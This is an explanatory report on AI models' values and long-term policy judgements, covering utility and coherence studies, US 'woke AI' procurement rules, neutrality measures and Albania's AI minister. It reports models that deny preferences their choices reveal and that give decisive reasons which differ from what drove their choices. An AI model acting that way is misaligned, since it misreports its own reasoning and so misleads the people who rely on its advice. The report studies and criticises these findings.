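Mazeika and colleagues tested how models trade one good against another by varying the number of lives saved in different countries. They fitted the curve U = a × ln(N) + b, where U is the utility a model assigns to saving N lives, and a and b can differ between countries. GPT-4o's choices implied that about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life. Its choices also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. The team notes that the same model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

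The figure of 10 depends on both the gap between countries and how much the score rises with the number of lives saved. Suppose that saving one Japanese person scores 1.15 points more than saving one American, and that every tenfold increase in lives adds 1.15 points. Saving ten Americans then scores the same as saving one Japanese person. If a tenfold increase added only half as much, the same gap would imply a rate of 100 to one. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a strong bias or from scores that rise little as more lives are saved.

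The curve is also an odd guide for a planner. If it held at every scale, saving eight billion people instead of 800 million would matter no more than saving ten people instead of one. Anyone who puts survival first, or who counts expected deaths, would have to reject it.

On politics, the team compared models' choices among 150 US policy proposals with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, using a Llama model to simulate all the politicians. The models clustered tightly together, which the team considered consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning answers, a concern that US government rules on AI now address. Because the politicians were simulated, the comparison shows only where the models stand relative to another model's simulation of American politics.

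To test how models weigh the future, Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 now or a different sum 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, the researchers worked out the later sum the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows, rather than the constant rate that Stern and Nordhaus used. The researchers concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

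The shape of the discount curve can greatly change the value placed on distant damage. Suppose a sum t years away is worth 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1t) of its face value. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is then worth $91 billion today. A constant rate of about 8.4% a year matches this curve at five years, but reduces the $1 trillion to about $0.3 billion. Answers about personal money over five years are a poor basis for choosing between these figures. They also concern a discount rate for money, so they can't show how much of that rate is δ, the pure time part.

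Hyperbolic discounting also makes planners change their minds. With the same curve, a planner offered $1,000 in ten years or $1,080 in eleven prefers to wait for the larger sum, because the two are worth $500 and $514 today. Ten years later, the $1,080 is still a year away and worth $982, so the planner takes the $1,000. Many people behave this way, but a government that did would keep abandoning its long-term commitments.

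### A citizens' assembly without citizens

Mazeika and colleagues proposed replacing such values with those of a citizens' assembly, and tried this on a small Llama model. For each question, a larger Llama model played ten Americans whose age, job, income and other characteristics came mostly from US census data. One randomly chosen "citizen" spoke in each of two turns, and then all ten voted. The team trained the small model to reproduce the split of the votes. On 3,187 questions held back from training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7% to 79.6%.

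The test questions drew on the same list of 373 outcomes as the training questions, so the result is weak evidence that the new preferences extend to unfamiliar subjects. The assembly also had no human members, since one model simulated Americans' views and another was trained to adopt them. DeepMind's virtual assembly, by contrast, asked 200 real people, who could reject a statement they disliked. Real citizens could supply the votes here instead, but the authority would then come from them, and the model would only store their answers.

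### One hundred ladders

A scale can match the choices a model has already made and still fail on new ones, so a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes is a fairly easy test. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) therefore changed the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers A to B and improved A to A, but B to improved A, its preferences form a circle.

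They took statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step "ladder". A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a ruinous slump at step 1 to a barely noticeable slowdown at step 7. Human reviewers had 35 ladders revised, and GPT-5.5 then audited all 146, partly by trying to put the shuffled steps back in order. The team kept the 100 that passed every check.

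The model then compared each step with the same 30 alternatives, such as an unrelated event in politics or science. It made each choice 20 times, ten in each order, for a total of 4,200 choices per ladder and about 420,000 per model. The main test, strict monotonicity, checks whether the model chooses the step at least as often each time the step improves. Here are three constructed results against one alternative.

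| | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | Pass |
| Second model's wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | Fail |
| Third model's wins out of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |

The second model fails because of one lost choice at step 5. A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 such rows that pass. The table gives the real scores for the six models tested both with and without reasoning before the answer. The last two columns show how many rows had a statistically clear upward trend.

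| Model | Pass, reasoning off | Pass, reasoning on | Clear trend, off | Clear trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

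The average pass rate across all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger standard model both with and without reasoning, and an old 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60.0%, slightly above standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped five of the six models, especially the smallest GPT-5.4 model, which gained the most.

Ajayi and colleagues describe their test as deliberately strict. Seven different numbers in random order would form a rising sequence only once in 5,040 tries, so even a modest pass rate means that the steps influence the answers. Their gentler tests confirm this, since knowing the step helped to predict held-back choices on 95.1% of ladders. They also accept that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to tell apart, in which case a failure reflects the ladder and not the model. But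 when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the one intended as better 97.3% of the time, so many of the failures seem to conflict with the models' own judgements.

The test is also too lenient, because a model that never picks any step passes, like the third model in the constructed example, even though it has shown no sensitivity to improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average results hardly changed from step to step. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of rows with a clear upward trend. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models giving the same answer at every step.

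With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. These percentages are weak evidence because the test had only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which is plausible. If more ladders showed the same pattern, it would be a problem for anyone who wanted a model to decide how much freedom to give up for safety.

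### When the question comes back

The simplest test of stability is to ask the same question again. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two Claude models gave the same answers 97.5% and 98.8% of the time when researchers repeated prompts two to four weeks later. A third model, run at a setting that makes answers more random, gave the same answers 85.6% of the time.

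*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much more fluctuation. When asked the same subjective question five times, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers more than half the time, though they were consistent on mathematics. But the subjective task was to guess which emoji belonged to a tweet, which reveals little about moral judgement. The paper's comparison of answers with the correct emoji is more useful, because it showed that models often repeated a wrong answer, so a model's consistency does not show that its answer is right.

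Models' judgements change more when a question is presented differently than when it is repeated. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 129,156 judgements on everyday dilemmas from four models. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since the narrator can affect what a reader infers about the people involved. But the underlying conflict was the same, and a person's claim to fair treatment shouldn't depend on who tells the story.

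*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preferences in *Utility Engineering* hold when the task changes. The researchers gave five models the same choices in a neutral form and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

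A shift of that size could easily reverse a policy, such as the government's choice between preventing 8 million expected deaths and meeting the basic needs of 300 million people, which is 37.5 people for each death. A model that treats one death as equal to the unmet needs of 25 people would choose to meet the needs. If its rate were multiplied by 2.47, one death would equal the unmet needs of about 62 people, and the model would choose to prevent the deaths. The minister would therefore get opposite advice depending on whether the model was drafting a news article or a Reddit post.

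These results are more compatible than they first appear, because the two studies varied different things. Mazeika and colleagues mainly checked whether irrelevant changes disturbed the rankings, and found that they didn't. Trhlik and colleagues changed the model's task. A language model learns how people write in many settings, and people weigh things differently in a news report than in a video script, so there may be no single exchange rate to find.

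### What models say and what they do

Most of these experiments record stated preferences, since the answers have no consequences for the model or anyone else. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gave the choices a small consequence by requiring 20 models from ten providers to do whichever task they picked. The models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks, and they chose the short version of a tedious task more often than the short version of a creative one. What developers train models to do does not obviously explain many of these preferences.

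A preference that a model states in a questionnaire may not influence what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had orderly preferences, which predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low, such as saving people of a particular nationality. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

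A professional might also do equally good work for a cause she likes less. But the models could do better, because the texts they wrote after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They also wrote worse texts when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. The measured rankings are real patterns in the models' answers, but this experiment gives little reason to call them goals that a model pursues.

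The gap between models' stated values and their choices also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that letting models answer neutrally when asked about values in the abstract brings their stated values closer to their forced choices, because it filters out weak preferences. When models can also stay neutral in concrete scenarios, many keep answering that it depends, and the correlation between stated values and choices falls to around zero or below. A forced choice can therefore make a model appear to have a firm preference when it would otherwise have declined to rank the options. Declining might be more sensible for a question such as how much hunger to accept for a little more safety.

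A minister would also want to know why a model recommended one policy over another. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of options rated low, medium or high on four qualities. In the policy version, the qualities were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. The model had to choose the option that would most improve a community over five years and name the quality that mattered most. The researchers used earlier choices to work out how much weight the model gave each quality.

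Across drugs, policy and software, these weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the quality a model named as decisive matched the one indicated by the weights only 61.0% of the time. Both figures were higher for policy, at 83.2% and 69.7%. Freedman and Toni acknowledge that the weights are estimates, so errors in them may explain some of the mismatches. Even so, someone who debated only the model's stated reason would often miss the quality that drove its choice.

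### Where a view of the far future can come from

Training can give a model a view about future generations for reasons unrelated to any argument. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment on longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a leading moral priority. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one character defended a moral position and another asked questions. Some speakers wanted to put future generations first, and others people alive today. A sweatshirt, cup or similar object linked each speaker to an elite university such as Yale or a less prestigious one such as Wichita State.

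The researchers made three versions. Speakers from elite universities always defended the future in the first and always defended the present in the second, while in the third the speakers' universities were random. Afterwards the model answered 16 open questions about moral priorities and made 24 choices between fictional charities.

| Training | Open answers that put the future first | Choice of the future-focused charity |
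|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite speakers defend the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite speakers defend the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Changing which speakers wore the Yale sweatshirts raised the share of future-focused answers from 21.1% to 54.8%. *Story Imprinting* explains this by the speakers' resemblance to the helpful assistant that developers had trained the model to be. In the paper's other experiments, models picked up habits mainly from characters similar to that assistant, and the assistant apparently resembles people from elite universities. Models can also pick up preferences that a character never states. After reading stories in which a helper's body language suggested a liking for spreadsheets, another model chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66% of the time, up from 36%.

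The random version hardly changed the model's open answers, but it raised the share of choices going to the future-focused charity from 16.3% to 69.2%. The model therefore seemed to favour the present in its essays but the future when it gave money away. The researchers had seen similar side effects from neutral stories in other experiments and don't claim to know why they occur.

These were small, artificial datasets, and each story mentioned the university several times. Ordinary training uses far more varied text, in which such effects might cancel out or accumulate. The experiment shows that a model's position on what we owe the future can depend on a detail irrelevant to whether the position is right, though it doesn't show that present models acquired their views this way.

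The chatbots' agreement on stewardship fits a wider pattern of language models expressing similar values. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar rankings, and suspected that overlapping training data was the cause. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from online advice forums, and all three tended to favour exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection. Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models clustered at the edge of the range of human values or beyond it, and most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

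### Coherent and correct

A criterion has to rank the options, so incoherent judgements cannot serve as one. Suppose a model prefers preventing 8 million deaths to feeding 300 million people, but reverses that preference when someone rewords the question. The ranking then depends on the wording, so whoever writes the question can determine the result.

Making the model coherent would solve that problem, but coherent models can still disagree. Suppose two models pass every ladder, but one treats a death as equal to the unmet needs of 25 people and the other treats it as equal to the unmet needs of 100. The first would feed the 300 million, and the second would prevent the 8 million deaths. Both have perfect scores, so the government can't use the scores to choose between them.

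Greater coherence can make a bad value more harmful. A model that always counted ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life would be more predictable than one that did so only in some settings, but it would treat Americans unfairly every time. Ajayi and colleagues therefore say that trust in an AI requires values that are reasonable as well as coherent, though their ladders test only coherence.

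Human judgements also change with the framing of a question, as defenders of machine advice can fairly point out. Ajayi and colleagues tested no people, so nobody knows how a minister would score on the ladders. But a minister's right to decide comes from an election or appointment rather than from coherence, and voters or a parliament can take it away. A model offered as a better source of goals than politics needs some other justification, and at present researchers have mainly measured its consistency.

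A machine's ranking of long-term goals needs further justification. The ranking should keep the same trade-offs, not just the same broad order, when the task changes. Developers could also retrain copies of the model with irrelevant details swapped, as in the university experiment, and check that its view of the future stays the same. A view that changes with such details might still be correct, just as a person can pick up a true belief from a charming teacher, but the model's holding it would not be evidence for it.

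Passing those tests would make the answer dependable, but even if there are moral facts, consistency alone could not show that a model had found them. The answer would still need reasons that people can examine, and reasons can be good whatever produced them. If a model argues that future people's welfare counts equally because the date of a person's birth is morally irrelevant, readers can assess that premise as they would Sidgwick's, regardless of the model's own preferences. If people have heard the reasons and still disagree about how many people's needs outweigh one death, someone with the authority to decide has to set the number. A ladder test could then check whether the model applies that number consistently.

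## The US government's rules for ideologically neutral AI

The US government's policy is that the language models it buys should not take political sides at all. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
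- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", short for diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order doesn't apply to models that companies sell to private customers.

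The question "Should the world limit economic growth for the sake of later generations?" is a useful test of these principles. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how much damage growth will do, and partly on value judgements, such as how much weight to give later people.

### From the order to the contract

The budget office, OMB, turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo by its director, Vought (2025), directs agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Vendors must supply a policy on acceptable use, a description of the model and its test results, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For some uses, agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests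 and for the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Agencies must make compliance a condition of payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order then requires the vendor to pay for removing the model.

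The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. It consists mainly of templates that officials can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). According to the trade publication MeriTalk, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output appears to violate the principles. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly, which might deter smaller companies from bidding.

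Standards already differ between agencies. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) forbids a system to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, removed a ban on ideological judgements from an earlier draft of its own clause. GSA now asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, though the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect for new solicitations on 19 October, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

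The difference matters for a model that favours limiting growth only because its training text happened to lean that way. This model wouldn't violate the order, which forbids developers to build in such judgements intentionally. But it would probably violate the Energy Department's clause, which covers a model's default behaviour whatever the developer intended. Taken literally, though, the clause would also forbid a model to disfavour the viewpoint that slavery is acceptable. Officials can't have meant this, so they have to decide which viewpoints deserve neutral treatment, and the clause contains no rule for deciding.

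### Two meanings of "equity"

The order calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. It uses the term to mean distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent races and sexes, building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex. These all concern fairness between social groups, whereas welfare economists who study equity between generations are concerned with fairness between people born at different times. The finite anonymity axiom, for example, does not mention race or sex.

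A constructed example separates the two. The numbers are levels of welfare for two equally large groups, X and Y.

| | X now | Y now | X later | Y later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Policy 2 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 5 |

Policy 1 is equal between groups but leaves the later generation much worse off. Policy 2 is equal between generations but leaves group Y far behind in both generations. Someone can care about either kind of equity without caring about the other.

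The two can overlap in politics. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) quotes the chair of Congress's DEI caucus promising to "correct generational injustices". The phrase here most naturally refers to disadvantages passed down from earlier generations, whereas Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about people not yet born.

The order's description of DEI doesn't cover equity between generations, so a compliant model could discuss it as a long-term goal and explain the criticisms of it. The model could calculate that spending $20 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worthwhile at one of the two official US discount rates (3%) but not at the other (7%). It could write the best case for limiting growth if a user asked for it, because the order allows judgements that users request. It could probably even recommend limits,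 as long as it stated the value premise openly.

A recommendation is harder to defend when its premise is hidden. A developer who secretly trained a model to give later people equal weight would arguably be building in an ideological judgement, and so would one who secretly trained it to use a 7% discount rate, which gives people in the distant future almost no weight. Few users would report a dollar figure as ideological, but a sentence about fairness to future people might well lead to a notice of violation. A cautious vendor might therefore train its model to avoid the word "equity" but keep using the discount rate.

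The government's rules still depend on some idea of equity. The Energy Department says bias matters in federal purchasing because the government is obliged "to serve all citizens equitably". This presumably means treating citizens even-handedly, which most supporters of DEI would also claim as their aim.

### The arguments for and against the order

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protecting Americans from AI answers that ideology has made less accurate. The order's defenders have evidence that models leaned politically. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) cites tests in which most models answered political quizzes like left-leaning libertarians. He also describes an early 2024 experiment in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had models discuss politics with people and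 include the models' own thoughts. People of all political leanings became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden.

That shift was larger than Trump's later margin in the popular vote, although an intention stated after one conversation may not last until election day. Stray adds that the shift alone doesn't prove bias, because people may have heard good arguments. But a government that gave millions of people a tool with such an effect would in practice be campaigning with public money. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Rawls, who wrote that neutrality may mean that the state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive view of life over another. Democrats have as much reason as Republicans to want such a rule, since either party may be in power when the government next buys a model.

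Critics reply that the order is itself ideological. Its only example of an ideology is DEI, which conservatives oppose. Vought's memo omits "such as DEI" from its definition of neutrality, but the order still contains the phrase.

Two of the order's examples of biased AI support the critics' point better than its silence about conservative ideologies does. In one, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. That is a factual error, so truth-seeking is enough to rule it out. In the other, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Almost everyone would reject that answer, but no fact shows it to be false. It is wrong because preventing mass death matters more than avoiding an insult, and that is a value judgement that puts survival first. The order's drafters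 evidently want models to hold some values, and they count a value as neutral when nearly everyone shares it.

This is a sensible policy for extreme cases, but it gives little guidance on limiting growth, where no such agreement exists. The two principles can also conflict. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question, so a model that never mentioned it would be less truthful, but one that relied on the concept might look ideological. The order probably allows a model to report the research, but a vendor whose payment depends on compliance may not risk letting it do so.

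FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* reports that some experts thought the administration wanted to control the information people get from AI. In *Tech leader*, published by the free-market R Street Institute, Mark Dalton questioned a similar, earlier Pentagon requirement for "model objectivity", asking what objectivity would mean when a model recommends which targets to attack first. Hickok (2026) objects that Vought's memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. An agency that relies on these evaluations when buying AI needs to know what they measure.

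### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody could build a perfectly neutral model, for several reasons that apply to the growth question:

- No point on the political spectrum is neutral. Limiting growth slightly is a moderate policy, but it is still a policy, with supporters and opponents.
- Silence favours the stronger side. If models refuse to discuss limits, growth continues, because that is what happens already.
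- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject.
- Nobody can fully verify it. An answer's consequences are uncertain, and its author's intentions are hidden.

Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. The people who select a model's training data bring their own biases to it. And because models generate text partly at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

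These arguments show that every answer favours something, but it doesn't follow that all answers are equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues accept this, and follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. They propose eight techniques for approximating it, which apply to a single answer, a whole system, or all the systems people use. They rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. The table applies the techniques to the growth question, and its last column lists the criteria each one fails.

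| Level | Technique | What happens when someone asks | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, control |
| Answer | Avoidance | It gives related facts, such as recent growth rates | Clarity, control |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
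| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone much the same answer | Control |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Users get a model that shares their politics | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall slant | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Different models give clearly different answers | Safety, clarity |

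Uniform neutrality fails on only one quality, but a model could meet its formal definition by telling every user that a 7% discount rate settles the matter. Refusal and avoidance resolve none of the value judgements. A model can seem to take a side even by stating a harmless fact, such as the present budget share when asked how much to spend on schools.

The two kinds of transparency are closest to the order, which lets vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A label that reads "this answer favours limiting growth" warns the user about the answer but doesn't reveal the premise behind it. A label that reads "this answer gives people born in 2150 the same weight as people alive today" would be far more useful. Developers can also disclose only the premises they know about, and it is doubtful that they know the ones a model learned from its training text.

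Reasonable pluralism reveals the most about a disagreement, because presenting both sides requires explaining why they disagree. A model's answer could explain that one side gives later people equal weight and the other discounts their welfare. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Many people might think it unreasonable to count only effects on Americans in a debate about the whole world, yet the 2003 federal guidance on regulation told agencies to count domestic effects. Presenting every view equally can also make a weak factual claim seem as credible as a strong one.

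### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, would settle such questions with a survey. He rejects the idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide good arguments. He also thinks objectivity is too weak a standard. An answer about growth could contain only true statements and still be one-sided, if it listed the diseases and famines that prosperity ended but left out pollution.

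His alternative is "maximum equal approval". Researchers show people on each side of a controversy the same answer and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate that all sides can reach together. Suppose one camp wants to limit growth and the other opposes limits, and a model has drafted two answers:

| Draft | Camp for limits approves | Camp against approves | Average of the camps |
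|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: a full case for limits, and a sentence on technology | 85% | 35% | 60% |
| Answer 2: both cases in detail | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Stray's rule selects Answer 2, although Answer 1 has the higher average. The rule doesn't require anyone to like the answer's conclusion or change their mind, so it is easier to meet than the Habermas Machine's standard of endorsement. Stray thinks the best answer to the most divisive questions might win only 20% approval from each side, because partisans tend to see even careful, balanced reporting as biased.

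Stray's definition is ambiguous about whether the two camps' approval must be exactly equal. Suppose 70% of the first camp and 60% of the second approve of Answer 3. Both camps prefer it to Answer 2, but requiring exact equality would rule it out. Choosing the answer with the highest approval in its least satisfied camp avoids this problem and seems closer to what Stray wants.

The rule also gives camps equal weight whatever their size. If the camp for limits had 100 members and the other had 900, each person in the smaller camp would affect the result nine times as much as each person in the larger. Stray defends this as fair to minorities, arguing that people with different views have equal dignity. That premise is attractive, but someone who believes in majority rule could reject it because treating camps equally is not the same as treating people equally.

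The choice of which camps to count can change which answer wins. Suppose a third camp wants rich countries to stop growing and poor ones to continue, and only 20% of its members think Answer 2 represents them. Answer 4 covers all three positions more briefly and gets 45% approval from each camp. Answer 2 was better when there were two camps, because its lowest approval rate was 55%, but the third camp lowers that to 20%, so Answer 4 is now better. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or perhaps those with consequences for many people. Later generations can't take the survey, although this question affects them most.

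On the growth question, maximum equal approval exposes any premise that one camp would object to. The camp that favors limits, for example, would notice an unstated discount on distant harms. But if all the camps ignored the effects on animals, an answer that left animals out could win full approval.

### How companies measure even-handedness

Developers can use these methods only if they can measure the results. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic drew attention to its chatbot's neutrality in November 2025, as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an essay for the Democrats' healthcare policies and another for the Republicans'. An AI grader checks whether the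 two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also records how often a model acknowledges the other side and how often it refuses.

The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Developers have since released newer versions of all these models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. This probably didn't distort the ranking much, since two rivals scored higher and GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time. But the two graders applied different standards of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

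OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month earlier, takes a different approach. Its researchers wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five political slants each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An AI grader penalises five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
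- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the worst scores for two older models were 0.138 and 0.107. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did, which gives the order's defenders some further support. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero.

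OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most questions aren't about politics. If one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of the political answers showed bias.

Suppose Anthropic's test asked a model for one essay in favour of limiting growth and one against. The test would catch a model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. But the pair could get full marks even if both essays valued later harms at a 7% discount rate and counted only human welfare. OpenAI's grader would penalise a model that gave its own opinion or left out a side the grader classed as legitimate, but it might not flag a discount rate inside a calculation.

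The choice of topics also limits what the tests can detect. OpenAI drew its topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from prominent cultural issues, and Anthropic concentrated on current American politics. Neither main US party proposes to limit growth for the sake of later generations, so a model could pass both tests without being asked about it. Any other value that both parties share or neglect would be equally hard to detect.

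Agencies could close some of this gap under their existing contracts. The Department of Energy clause provides for bias tests that the government defines, and these could compare a model's answers under different assumptions instead of its treatment of different political parties. A tester might ask a model to assess the same limit on growth at discount rates of 1%, 3% and 7%. The tester could then repeat the question without giving a rate, and check which rate the model used and whether it disclosed that rate. This would reveal the model's default, but an official would still have to choose the rate. The clause leaves such choices to people, since it makes AI outputs advisory and forbids contractors to present them as replacing human judgement in decisions with legal or significant effects.

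## An AI minister in Albania and the case for AI in public office

The US Department of Energy's contract clause makes AI outputs advisory, but Albania's government has given an AI system the title of minister. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would take charge of public procurement, the state's purchases of roads, equipment and services. Its main duty was to assess each bid independently, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama asked Diella to keep tenders free of corruption, not to choose goals for Albania.

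### The appointment

Diella, whose name means "sun", started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain official documents on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU wants the country to reduce corruption first. In El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins" and argues that technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffees.

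Rama described Diella's job in two different ways. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, written at the time of the appointment, reports him saying that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and notes that the government gave no details of human oversight. El País quotes him denying that the government was handing over final decisions. On that account, Diella would only process data and give quick answers. The title of minister suggested the first role, which carries far more power.

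Legal responsibility was clearer. The Tirana Times (2025) reported that the president's decree appointing Rama as prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella.

In parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. They asked whom the police would arrest if the new minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. In a speech on a screen, Diella's avatar replied that it had no relatives to favour, no friends to give contracts to and no emotions to cloud its judgement, and that its loyalty was "mathematical". A month later, at a conference in Berlin, Rama joked, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father", according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). His joke described the legal position more accurately than the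 speech did, because the government owned the system and could change it.

### The arrests and the lawsuit

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. The prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group. They also suspect that members of the scheme kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him, to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

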